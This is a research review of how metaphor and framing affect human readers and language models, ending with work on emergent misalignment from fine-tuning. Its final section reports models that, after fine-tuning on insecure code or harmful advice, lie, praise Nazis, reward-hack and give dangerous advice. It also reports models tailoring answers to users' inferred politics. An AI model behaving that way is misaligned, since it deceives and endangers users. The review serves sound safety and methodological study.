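### Explaining a null result afterwards

Stanojević and colleagues suggested several conditions that might explain their result. Americans may have become so concerned about climate change that no metaphor could raise their concern further. The two versions used nearly the same words in a different order, so they may have lacked vivid imagery. Metaphors of the form "crime is a beast" may also be more effective than those that rely on a verb, such as "approaching".

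Each suggestion is reasonable, but existing data count against some of them. Average urgency was near the top of the scale, so it had little room to rise. But willingness to change behaviour averaged about 3.4 out of 5 and distress about 3.3, and the metaphor had no detectable effect on those either. The grammatical explanation doesn't fit the Amsterdam experiments, which used "Crime is a beast" and found no effect. Stanojević and colleagues also asked how strongly people believed in climate change. They reported how belief correlated with people's answers, but not whether the metaphor worked better on sceptics, which they could have tested.

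These explanations can be flexible enough to fit opposite results. In an earlier study that also varied the speed and timing of climate change, metaphors had more influence on sceptics, and the researchers suggested that everyone else was already too concerned for metaphors to change their views. Gaele and colleagues found the larger change in attitudes among Democrats, who all accepted that humans are causing climate change. A theorist can explain a larger effect on believers by saying that sceptics resisted the metaphor. Unless the theorist predicts, before seeing the data, which group will respond more, neither result is evidence for the theory.

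The same problem affects both sides of the crime dispute. After four null results, Steen and colleagues wrote that the findings suggested "the existence of boundary conditions". But a null result can establish a boundary only if the effect appears under other conditions, and it didn't appear in any of their experiments.

### Frames as information

If frames convey information, as Flusberg and colleagues hold, a frame should matter less to someone who already has the information, distrusts the writer or doesn't draw the implied conclusion. The basketball result fits this well, because fans already knew what the description conveyed.

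In another experiment, people read a report of a study in which boys and girls had performed equally well in mathematics. Readers tended to think that boys had more natural ability if the report began by saying that girls do "just as well as boys", and that girls had more if it began by saying that boys do just as well as girls. The bias disappeared when the sentence said that the two did equally well. Readers seem to have assumed that the writer used the better group as the standard. Related studies found a larger effect among people who were more sensitive to this implication, as this explanation predicts.

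This is a strong argument that a real framing effect need not appear everywhere. It also implies that "beast" should influence readers less if they already have detailed figures on the kinds of crime in Addison.

But the account also needs advance predictions, because without them researchers can attribute any effect to an informative frame and any null result to an uninformative one. Flusberg and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually can't tell without a lot of testing whether a change in wording is strong enough to have an effect. They recommend more precise models, preregistration (publishing a study's plan before collecting data) and more direct replications.

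Some framing effects do not depend on what readers think the writer meant. People form a better impression of someone when a list of that person's traits begins with a good one. Flusberg and colleagues report that this effect remained when participants believed that a computer had put the traits in random order. Researchers could test the crime metaphor the same way, by telling half of the readers that a computer had chosen the word "beast" or "virus" at random. If the metaphor works by suggesting what the writer knows about Addison, the judgments of "beast" and "virus" readers should differ less in that half.

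## Can studies of human readers tell us anything about language models?

The size of metaphor's effect on people doesn't predict the size of its effect on a language model, but studies of both face some of the same problems of inference. Much of the crime dispute was about what baseline the metaphors needed, when the researchers settled the coding, and how far one text about one city could support a general claim. These problems come from the design of a study, so they arise whether people or software supply the answers.

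### Why effect sizes do not carry over

The size of an effect in a model depends partly on settings that people don't have, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks among possible continuations. Suppose a model must answer "police" or "schools", and gives "police" a probability of 49% after the virus report and 51% after the beast report. With ordinary sampling, the gap is two percentage points. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the more likely answer, so the same model never recommends police after the virus report and always does after the beast report. The gap is then 100 points, even though the model's underlying probabilities are the same.

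A further problem is that standardised effects depend on how widely answers spread. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that several comparisons have found less variation in models' answers than in people's. A four-point shift in ratings gives a Cohen's d of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 20, but if it is 5, the same shift gives a d of 0.8, which is large by convention.

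### Problems of inference do carry over

A study that compares "beast" with "virus" needs a control with literal wording, whether its subjects are people or models. Model studies also need a baseline for sampling variation, so *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a study of gain and loss wording, compares the difference between frames with the difference between repeated runs of one prompt.

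The way responses are coded can also change the results of studies on language models. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran classic psychology experiments on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In one experiment, a model had to divide points between two groups, and in some conditions it refused up to 24% of the time. The software at first counted these refusals as unreadable answers because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes. Correcting that was plainly right. Bose also dropped a planned summary score after seeing the results, arguing that a single number hid how much the experiments differed. Bose discloses this change and gives a sensible reason, but the change deserves the same caution as the late reclassification of neighbourhood watches.

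Adding conditions after the fact may be a bigger danger with models than with people, because each extra condition is so easy to test. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with four ways of describing the participant and reported all 40 combinations. If a metaphor had no effect, someone who tested it on that many combinations at the 5% level should still expect two false positives, and could then claim that metaphors influence one particular model when it is given one particular description of the participant.

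### A thousand samples of one prompt

Researchers can sample a model many thousands of times. With 10,000 answers to each version of the crime report, the margin of error on the gap would be about 1.4 percentage points, far smaller than in any of the human experiments. But the result would cover only one model and two prompts. Human readers differ in age, politics and experience, so we can learn something about other readers from a thousand people's answers, while a thousand samples of one prompt are more like one person answering the same question a thousand times with no memory of the earlier answers. More samples can't show what the model would recommend for another city, or if the report used different words for the same facts.

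In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave GPT-3.5 materials from 14 studies in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated psychology experiments on people. They couldn't analyse six of the 14 because different runs gave nearly the same answer, even to questions about politics or morality, which they called the "correct answer" effect.

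A common remedy is to give each run a persona, such as an age, occupation and political party. In a pilot study reported in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier found that personas made the average variance of answers 2.4 times as large. But the experimenter wrote this variety into the prompt, and it can overwhelm the effect being measured. When Bose tested whether a model would return a favour, runs with an agreeable persona always complied with the request and runs with a disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not they had received a favour.

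### Exact repetition, while the model lasts

Models have one clear advantage over people as experimental subjects, because a model's weights stay the same unless someone trains it further. Thibodeau and Boroditsky attributed some of their changing results to a shift in public opinion between 2011 and 2014, and nobody could go back and question the public of 2011 again. If a repeated experiment on the same weights gives a different result that sampling can't explain, the procedure must have changed.

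A model's fixed weights would also have settled the argument about pre-tests. An experimenter can ask a model to rank policies without the report in one conversation and with it in another, so the first ranking can't influence the second.

This advantage disappears when a company withdraws a model. Grok 4.1 Fast went out of service while Liu and colleagues were still collecting data, so they had to use Grok 4.3 for part of one experiment. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, points out that companies can also change a model without notice, which can make a finding impossible to check. Researchers who use open-weight models can keep their own copies.

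### Published experiments in the training data

Thibodeau and Boroditsky published their crime experiments in an open-access journal, and popular articles such as National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?* retold the result. The training data of many models therefore probably include both the Addison report and the answers that psychologists expect from it. A model that favours police after reading "beast" may be reproducing the published finding, a problem known as contamination. Or it may link beasts with cages because ordinary English does, which would be a much more interesting result. Testing a model on the original text can't distinguish these two explanations.

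Researchers seldom check. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, only one of which used new scenarios.

Bose designed the experiments to detect contamination. Each had a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. One was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which several actors give the same wrong answer about the length of a line and about a third of people go along with them. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46% of textbook trials. With invented symbols in place of lines, the figure fell to 4%, as expected if the model had been drawing on the famous version. But gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 97% to 86% under the same conditions, so contamination can't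 explain every such result.

The results were different for Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where people choose the certain option about 50 percentage points more often when the wording is about lives saved rather than deaths. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the certain option under both wordings, with a gap of about two points. When the prompt named it, the gap was 62 points on the textbook problem and 79 on an invented one.

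Having a famous experiment in the training data is therefore not enough to make a model reproduce its result. The name may have worked as an instruction to behave like a participant, and Bose didn't test what a wrong name would do. The gap was larger on the invented problem, which is evidence that the model wasn't recalling the original percentages, but it could still have learned what framing experiments are supposed to find and applied that to a new case. Each version used a single scenario, so the difference between 62 and 79 may be peculiar to those two texts.

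*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* tested models on choices between money now and money later. The models showed several human framing effects but lacked others, which the paper interprets as a sign that they weren't simply repeating the literature. This argument is weak, since a model could reproduce the well-known findings and miss the obscure ones.

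Better evidence comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They asked GPT-4 how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, which had involved 119,330 people and 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies that were not public before the model's training data ended, whose results GPT-4 could not have memorised. But the task was to predict what people would do. A model may correctly predict that the word "beast" makes some readers favour prisons, without the word making its own answers more favourable to prisons.

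### Models as stand-ins for people

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) separates two purposes for rerunning human experiments on models: finding out whether models can replace human participants, and learning how the models themselves behave. A result that is a failure for the first purpose can still be informative for the second. If a metaphor shifted a model's answers three times as much as people's, the model would be a poor substitute for survey respondents, but the result would still matter to people who rely on the model's advice.

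Most of the large studies that rerun human experiments on language models test whether the models can stand in for human subjects. The largest, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), reran 156 experiments from psychology and management on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.

| Study | Human experiments | Agreement with people | Size of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
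| Cui and colleagues | 156 | 73–81% of main effects and 46–63% of interactions recurred | About 2–3 times as large |
| Liu and colleagues | 12 | Half of the human effects were absent or reversed | 54% of those in the right direction were under half or over twice the human size |
| Park and colleagues | 14, of which 8 were analysable | 37.5% of original results recurred | Not compared here |
| Wong and Maier | Pilot from Many Labs 2 | 7.7% of studies agreed without personas, 37.5% with them | Not compared here |
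| Ashokkumar and colleagues | 70 | Strong correlation with human effects | About twice as large |

The table omits the most important figure for metaphor research. Where the human studies had found no effect, Cui and colleagues' models produced a significant one in 68–83% of cases, about as often as they reproduced the effects that people did show. The comparison is rough, because a reproduced effect also had to go in the same direction as the human one. But if models show a significant effect about equally often whether or not people do, an effect in a model is almost no evidence of one in people. If a model favoured police after "beast", we still could not tell whether the original experiments or the Amsterdam ones were right about human readers.

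Cui and colleagues suggest that models may give less noisy data, which makes real effects easier to detect. Some human studies surely missed real effects because they were too small, as the metaphor literature shows. But the inflated effect sizes suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, and low variance alone would inflate a standardised effect.

Wong and Maier's pilot suggests the same, though it covers very few studies. Their percentages appear to represent 6 of 16 studies with personas and 1 of 13 without. Among the seven studies that had failed to replicate in people, the models matched the human result in one when given personas and in none without them.

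Liu and colleagues scored only hypotheses that later human research had supported, so a mismatch is harder to attribute to an unreliable original study. On the disease problem, their models often chose the certain option under both wordings, as Bose's did when the prompt didn't name the experiment. Telling a model to act as a human participant did not reliably improve agreement. Many of the ten models were small or inexpensive, and the three that Cui and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

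The rates also depend on the topic. Hullman and colleagues report that in Cui and colleagues' data the share of main effects that recurred fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive subjects such as race and gender. They also warn that answers can be accurate individually and still give a wrong estimate of an effect. In one simulation, a model's labels matched human labels 90% of the time, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, because the errors were related to the variable under study. Such errors are a serious problem when the effect is as small as a metaphor's. If a model overstated support for police by four points in the beast version only, the results would show a four-point metaphor effect even if the population had none.

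Studies of human readers may be an especially poor guide to how models respond to single-word changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested small changes in wording that greatly altered a question's meaning, and found that models' answers differed notably from people's. This was true even of Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

### Has anyone rerun the crime experiment on a model?

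As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the beast and virus report on language models. The closest is the opening figure of Hu and colleagues, which shows a model's response to each metaphor. The figure is a single illustration, with no counts of answers over repeated runs and no literal control. Hu and colleagues also note that the metaphor affected people only when it described crime and came before the evidence, and they leave it to future work to test whether the same is true of models.

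In *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models*, Flusberg and Holmes (2024) adapted a range of materials from human framing research, including figurative ones. Some, but not all, of the effects recurred. In their one-paragraph summary in the conference proceedings, they don't specify which effects recurred or whether the crime report was among the materials.

Rerunning the experiment on a language model would be easy, but a positive result would be hard to interpret because the text is familiar and the model could be recalling the published answer. To rule that out, researchers would need to find the same pattern with new issues and with metaphors that no well-known experiment has used. A null result would be somewhat easier to interpret, since both the "beast" metaphor and the published answer would have pushed the model towards police. Even then, the model might have recognised the test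 and given a deliberately balanced answer.

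## Does the wording of a prompt change a model's moral and political judgments?

Rewording a prompt often changes a model's moral or political answer, and a few kinds of wording shift answers in a predictable direction. The best evidence is for politically loaded terms and for dilemmas rewritten to stress one value over another. Researchers have hardly tested metaphor by itself.

### Sensitivity and direction

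Suppose a model judges 100 criminal cases and recommends prison in 50 of them. An experimenter rewords every case, and 20 recommendations change. If 10 go from prison to probation and 10 go the other way, the model is sensitive to wording but no harsher than before. If all 20 go from probation to prison, the new wording has made it harsher. The flip rate, the share of answers that change, is 20% either way.

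If a model's answers change with any rewording, it is harder to show that a metaphor changed them. Suppose any rewording flips 20 answers, and each flip is equally likely to go in either direction. The net change then has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 cases. A difference of eight cases would be unremarkable, but someone who compared one "beast" wording with one "virus" wording could easily mistake it for an effect of the metaphor. Real rewordings can produce larger differences, because an incidental feature such as a more formal tone may push many answers the same way. An experimenter needs several wordings of each frame to separate the metaphor's effect from these other effects.

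Added wording can change a model's decisions without consistently pushing them one way. When Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, added emotional stories to applications and medical cases, 194 of 6,734 decisions changed. About 45% of the changes favoured the person in the story and 55% went against them.

A wording effect is also stronger evidence if someone predicted its direction. In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues describe two theories of how emotional prompts affect a model's accuracy. One predicts that praise makes answers worse and the other that threats do, so a drop in accuracy after either would fit one of the theories. *Sticks and Stones* also objects that claims about models' behaviour often rest on fewer than 50 observations per condition.

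### Framing compared with paraphrasing

The most direct comparison of framing with ordinary rewording comes from Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*. They assembled 24,070 decisions with two options each, taken from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They first recorded which option a model chose, then used language models to rewrite the text in one of three ways that favoured the other option:

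- The value frame retold the scenario so that it stressed a value favouring the rejected option.
- The time frame described the rejected option in terms of the next days or weeks, and the chosen option in terms of months or years.
- The vividness frame turned the rejected option into an action scene, so that "censor the post" became "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

The baseline was a set of paraphrases made by translating the originals into another language and back. Three small open-weight models answered each version ten times, and the majority answer counted as the decision. The table gives the flip rate for each frame, then for the paraphrases.

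| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 39.9% (paraphrase 18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

The average flip rate of 28.6% in the abstract is Llama's overall figure. But paraphrasing alone flipped about 20% of Llama's decisions, so much of that instability is not due to framing.

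The value frame flipped more decisions than paraphrasing did in all three models and all four kinds of case. The evidence that it moved models towards the intended value is weaker, because every frame favoured the option the model had not first chosen. With only two options, any changed decision moves in the predicted direction, whatever caused it. The value frame also rewrites the whole story, which may disturb the model's answers more than translating the story back and forth does. A useful check would be to write frames that favour the model's first answer. If value frames steer the model, these should produce fewer flips than a paraphrase.

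Some of the value frames also changed the facts. In one original prompt, killing a child "could prevent a future disaster", although the narrator also describes the information as certain. The reframed version calls the killing "the one action that will prevent it", which rules out any alternative. The study's quality check gave this example the highest possible score, including for preserving facts. In another example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a moderator could reasonably treat those two posts differently.

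The time frame has the same problem, but more seriously, because how soon something will happen is itself a fact. This problem matters most in triage, where the frame had its largest effects. It flipped 79% of Llama's triage decisions, compared with 42% for paraphrases, and 56% of Mistral's, compared with 12.5%. A model that prioritizes the patient whose needs sound immediate may be triaging correctly. On moral dilemmas, the time frame flipped fewer decisions than paraphrasing did in Llama and Mistral, but more in Qwen.

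The vividness frame produced a null result, since on average it flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing did in any of the three models. Without the paraphrase baseline, a researcher could have reported that vivid language reverses up to 17% of a model's decisions.

Hwang and colleagues found the same ranking of the three frames in GPT-4o-mini and a small Gemini model. Flip rates ranged from 7% for vividness in GPT-4o-mini to 41% for values in the Gemini model. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, flipped 85% of decisions under the value frame, 87% under the time frame and 86% under the vividness frame. Such high and nearly identical rates look more like a fault in the procedure than an effect of framing, since the frames differed so much in the other models.

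They also told the three small models to judge objectively, and Llama's overall flip rate rose from 28.6% to 50.7%. They note that such prompts shift the answers to the unframed questions too, so part of the increase may come from the instruction itself rather than from a stronger framing effect.

### The same quarrel told differently

Another possible baseline is how often a model gives a different verdict when it is shown the same text again. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used this baseline with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned blame in each post to the narrator, the other party, both or neither. Each model judged each original post three times, and its most common verdict served as the reference. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then altered the posts while keeping the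 conflict the same.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips after a trivial edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Flips after a persuasive addition | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Flips after a change of narration | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Posts on which the three original runs disagreed | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |

Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped more verdicts than chance could explain for every model except DeepSeek. The paper concludes that these edits have no more effect than running the model again, but it compares two different measures. The last row counts every post on which any of three runs differed, whereas a flip is a difference between one new run and the majority. When a model's verdict on a post varies between two options, the second kind of disagreement is only one-third to two-thirds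 as common as the first. Chance should therefore flip at most about 2.6% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, well below the 7.3% that flipped after trivial edits.

Changing the narration had a much larger effect, which the paper attributes to point of view. A third-person version flipped 27.3% of verdicts, but a first-person version also flipped 21.3%. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version kept the point of view and mainly removed the forum's slang and conventions. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from rewriting the post and taking it out of its familiar setting, with perhaps six percentage points due to the third person. The study has no full paraphrase that keeps the forum style, so it can't show how many verdicts rewriting alone would flip.

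The persuasive additions are more relevant to framing, because each was meant to shift the verdict in a particular direction. When the narrator mentioned that other people disapproved, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone rose by 4.3 percentage points. That share also rose, by 1.9 points, when the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong, although this addition was meant to lower it. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody, but three blamed him after he added that he didn't think he had done anything wrong.

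These net shifts are much smaller than the flip rates of about 10%, because many flips cancelled each other out. The additions also contained information, since other people's disapproval is some evidence about who was at fault.

### Loaded political terms

The best evidence that wording shifts models' judgments in a predicted direction comes from politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) preregistered a prediction that models would lean towards whichever side's vocabulary a question used. They wrote pairs of questions on ten issues in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The questions in each pair differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Ten models answered each question five times on a five-point scale and five times in free text. Three of the models then scored the free-text answers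 on the same scale without being told which version of the question had prompted each answer.

Changing the terms moved answers by an average of 0.74 points in the predicted direction, and the effect was statistically significant for every model in both answer formats. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues didn't report a paraphrase baseline for these results, but their design makes a baseline less necessary for interpreting the average. Arbitrary effects of wording should favour each side about equally often and largely cancel across many issues, while an effect of political vocabulary should add up.

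A baseline matters more for the other main result, how often a model changed sides. The seven open-weight models did so in 16.9% of pairs and the three closed models in 4.2%. Two neutral wordings would also produce some reversals, so the excess due to loaded terms is unknown. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs on the five-point scale, compared with no more than 0.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The size of the effect also depended on the issue, at 1.10 points for the war in Gaza but only 0.28 for immigration, the source of the textbook example.

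It is less clear why loaded terms work. A model may adopt the judgment a term carries, as readers are supposed to do with a metaphor frame, or it may infer the user's politics from the vocabulary and adjust its answer to match. The experiment with loaded terms can't separate these explanations, but the same study shows that models do adapt to users. When the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative and left the question unchanged, the answers differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by as much as 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

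Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested questions with built-in assumptions, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. These had a larger average effect, 1.14 points, but the result is harder to interpret. In the five-point version, models rated their agreement with separate statements from each side, and the researchers reversed the scores for one side. An otherwise neutral model that leans half a point towards agreement with every statement would score 3.5 on one side's statements and, after reversal, 2.5 on the other's. This would look like a one-point framing effect, although the model had treated both sides identically. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recognise the problem and describe this result as a difference in agreement, not a change of policy.

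A bias towards disagreement would hide an effect instead. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested several models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned towards answering "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. People in surveys tend to lean towards "yes".

### The form of the answer

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues had already found that models' forced choices on political questionnaires disagreed with their open answers. Khan and colleagues (2025) found that measurements of models' cultural values were also unstable. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used both a five-point scale and free text for the questions with loaded terms and those with built-in assumptions. In the seven open-weight models, scores from the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue 71% of the time.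 The effect of loaded terms appeared in both formats, which makes it more convincing, but it was larger on the five-point scale for nine of the ten models. The researchers had predicted larger effects in free text.

Changing a prompt's format can flip as many verdicts as reframing the story. In the study of Reddit quarrels, asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions and comes before the conversation, changed 22.5%. The paper concludes that format matters more than content, but the two tests used different samples. The format test included equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, while in the full set more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable.

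The biggest change came from showing models the post with no instructions. The share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%, and 55% of verdicts changed. Part of that 55% is probably classification error, because a language model had to sort the free-form advice into five categories, and two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66% of answers.

The order and wording of the options also matter. *Yes is Harder than No* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one of the studies that Hwang and colleagues build on, is about differences between yes and no answers. The usual check is to reverse the question, since a model that answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?" If it doesn't, the cause could be a preference for the word "no", a preference for whichever answer comes first, or something else.

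*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes by varying the question, the order of the options and the answer labels independently. It tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. The answer's word and position explained most of the largest biases. In some newer models, different biases offset one another, so the models seemed almost unbiased on the usual check, which reverses the question. GPT-5.6 Luna showed a difference of 0.08 on this check, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards an answer because of its role in the question. That bias remained when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no". Asking the model to reason more reduced it to 0.22 but left the result of the usual check almost unchanged.

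Huang also found that the form of the question had most influence when a model was close to undecided. An experimenter who uses dilemmas on which a model has a firm view will therefore find little effect, and one who uses close calls will find more, even if the model is equally susceptible in both. Claude Opus 5, at its highest reasoning setting, was so decisive on Huang's dilemmas that it was impossible to tell from the data whether it was susceptible. The Reddit study found a similar pattern, with more flips on posts where a model's verdict already varied from run to run. So two models can have different flip rates just because they find different cases difficult.

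Free text worked much better in Huang's study than in the Reddit one. Models stated in their own words what they would do, and other models then classified the answers. About 97.5% of the answers committed to a course of action, and the two families of classifying models never put the same committed answer on opposite sides. The positions also correlated with separate graded ratings, at a median of 0.87. Free text probably worked better here because Huang asked models to decide between two courses of action, whereas the Reddit study let them give general advice and then fitted it to five categories of blame.

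Huang's study shows how easily an experimenter could mistake an effect of the answer format for a moral view, even in models that were recent in mid-2026. It doesn't show how models respond to reframed content, because Huang kept the text of each dilemma fixed.

### Emotional stories and fixed rules

The clearest null result concerns decisions with explicit rules. Chun and Elkins gave eight models nine cases involving grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. In one loan case, the applicant's credit score was 672 and the minimum was 680, so the correct decision was to refuse. One version of the prompt added a moving account of hardship. The control added a neutral passage of similar length, on a subject such as a botanical garden, so that prompt length alone could not explain a difference.

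The emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.4). The whole interval is within the range of three points either way that Chun and Elkins had judged too small to matter, which is much stronger evidence of no meaningful effect than a result that only fails to reach significance. More intense stories had no more effect than mild ones, and the result also held without the instruction to ignore personal stories. To check that the models could change their decisions, the researchers changed a relevant fact, for example by raising the credit score to 700. The models responded correctly 82% of the time, and most of the failures were in two grade appeals that depended on ambiguous documents.

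Chun and Elkins contrast this with human framing effects, which they estimate are about 100 times as large. But those figures come from other experiments, including studies of jurors told to disregard evidence, and no people judged the nine cases. Comparing a credit score with a threshold also leaves little room for judgment. The result is good evidence that emotional language won't make a model misapply a clear rule, but it provides little evidence about questions like Addison's, where no rule determines the answer. In an additional test with immigration cases, there was a small shift of 0.8 points.

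The null results on emotional stories and vivid options are some evidence against the idea that any striking language will sway a model. So is Bose's finding that gain and loss wording had almost no effect on a model that wasn't told it was taking part in a famous experiment.

### Metaphor by itself

None of these studies isolates the effect of metaphor. Flusberg and Holmes's is still the closest published test, and its results were mixed. In their illustration of the beast and virus prompts, Hu and colleagues also report that the two metaphors activated different neurons in a reasoning model, and that "beast" activated less empathetic concepts. But any two different words will produce some difference in a model's internal activity. Hu and colleagues would need to compare this difference with the one between two literal words, such as "problem" and "issue", before attributing it to metaphor.

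Real news would be a good source of material for such a test. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* rated the strength of framing in 63,926 Chinese headlines. It then found that four independently developed model families changed their judgments of how misleading and how severe the news was when they were given matched variants. A change in how misleading they judged the news to be may be reasonable, because one headline can be more misleading than another about the same event. The change in judged severity is more like the effect psychologists looked for with "beast" and "virus", but the headlines varied in framing generally, not specifically in metaphor.

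Calling crime a "beast" makes it more vivid and also stresses safety over other values. In the small models that Hwang and colleagues tested, vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase, while stressing a value had a much larger effect. If metaphors affect models, they may therefore do so mainly by suggesting which values are at stake. This is only a guess, and it may not apply to stronger models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are recent, but neither is its developer's most capable model, and no study here tested the leading models of December 2026.

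## Does metaphor or framing in training data change a model's alignment?

Framing in training data can change how widely a model misbehaves. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the model's bad responses the same and change only the stated reason for them. The evidence about metaphor is much weaker and comes mainly from one paper, in which Hu and colleagues report a strong causal link between metaphors in training data and misalignment. No other team appears to have published a replication as of December 2026.

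Both kinds of research are about emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after fine-tuning language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Other researchers have since produced similar effects by training models on bad medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and music, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is tested.

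Hu and colleagues propose that metaphors help bad behaviour spread by connecting one subject with another. Their example is "bypass", which literally means to go around a physical obstacle. They argue that a model trained on harmful medical advice that uses the word as a metaphor may link it to a general idea of evading controls, and then give harmful advice about computer security.

### Poetry before harmful advice

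In their first experiment, Hu and colleagues further trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on 42,700 poems, because poems contain many metaphors. They then fine-tuned it on harmful medical advice and asked it about other subjects. A comparison model had the same fine-tuning without the poems. They repeated the experiment with the smaller DeepSeek-R1-8B, using harmful legal advice. A language model graded each response for harm on a five-level scale, and the table gives the share in the top two levels. TruthfulQA is a public set of questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods.

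| Model | Test questions | No poetry | Poetry first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 24.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 23.8% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | TruthfulQA | 34.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Security | 7.0% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Medical | 24.4% | 33.8% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance in which questions Hu and colleagues asked. But the comparison model had no extra training, so the poems may have worked for reasons unrelated to metaphor. More training on any raw text might weaken the habits a chatbot's developer instilled, and poems also differ from ordinary advice in vocabulary, mood and layout. The natural control would be a model trained on the same amount of plain prose.

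In a test that comes closer to isolating metaphor, Hu and colleagues masked (blanked out) the metaphors in the poems and trained DeepSeek-R1-8B on what remained. Misaligned answers to security questions were 7.0% without poetry, 12.9% with masked poetry and 16.4% with intact poetry, so the masked poems still produced more than half of the rise. If each figure rests on 300 questions, as in the main poetry test, the gap between masked and intact poems is only about 1.2 standard errors. The result shows that much of the effect didn't depend on the masked words, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from metaphor, because some metaphors surely survived the masking.

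### Masking metaphors in the harmful data

The second experiment is more relevant to framing because it changes the harmful data themselves. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers who look for causes inside a finished model may mistake the results of training for its causes, so they intervened on the data. They prompted Qwen3-32B to find the metaphors in 19,000 harmful medical answers, masked the 49,772 it found, and fine-tuned a model on the remaining text. For the control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words), so any effect of deleting text should appear in both versions.

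The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B. The last column shows each gap divided by its standard error, based on an assumed 400 questions each on security and law and 500 from TruthfulQA. A value above about two is conventionally considered statistically significant.

| Test questions | Random masks | Metaphors masked | Gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 47.1% | 28.8% | 18.3 points | 5.4 |
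| Legal | 28.0% | 19.3% | 8.7 points | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 18.3% | 15.7% | 2.6 points | 1.1 |

In DeepSeek-R1-8B, the masking gaps were only 1.8, 2.8 and 4.8 points, all within about 1.5 standard errors of zero, so they are compatible with no effect. Hu and colleagues infer that larger models are more sensitive to metaphor. But they tested only two models, which differ in developer and training as well as size, so the contrast can't be attributed to size.

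Even the two significant results are less certain than they look, because the standard errors account only for the choice of questions. Two models fine-tuned on identical data can behave differently, and Hu and colleagues report no repeated training runs that would measure this variation.

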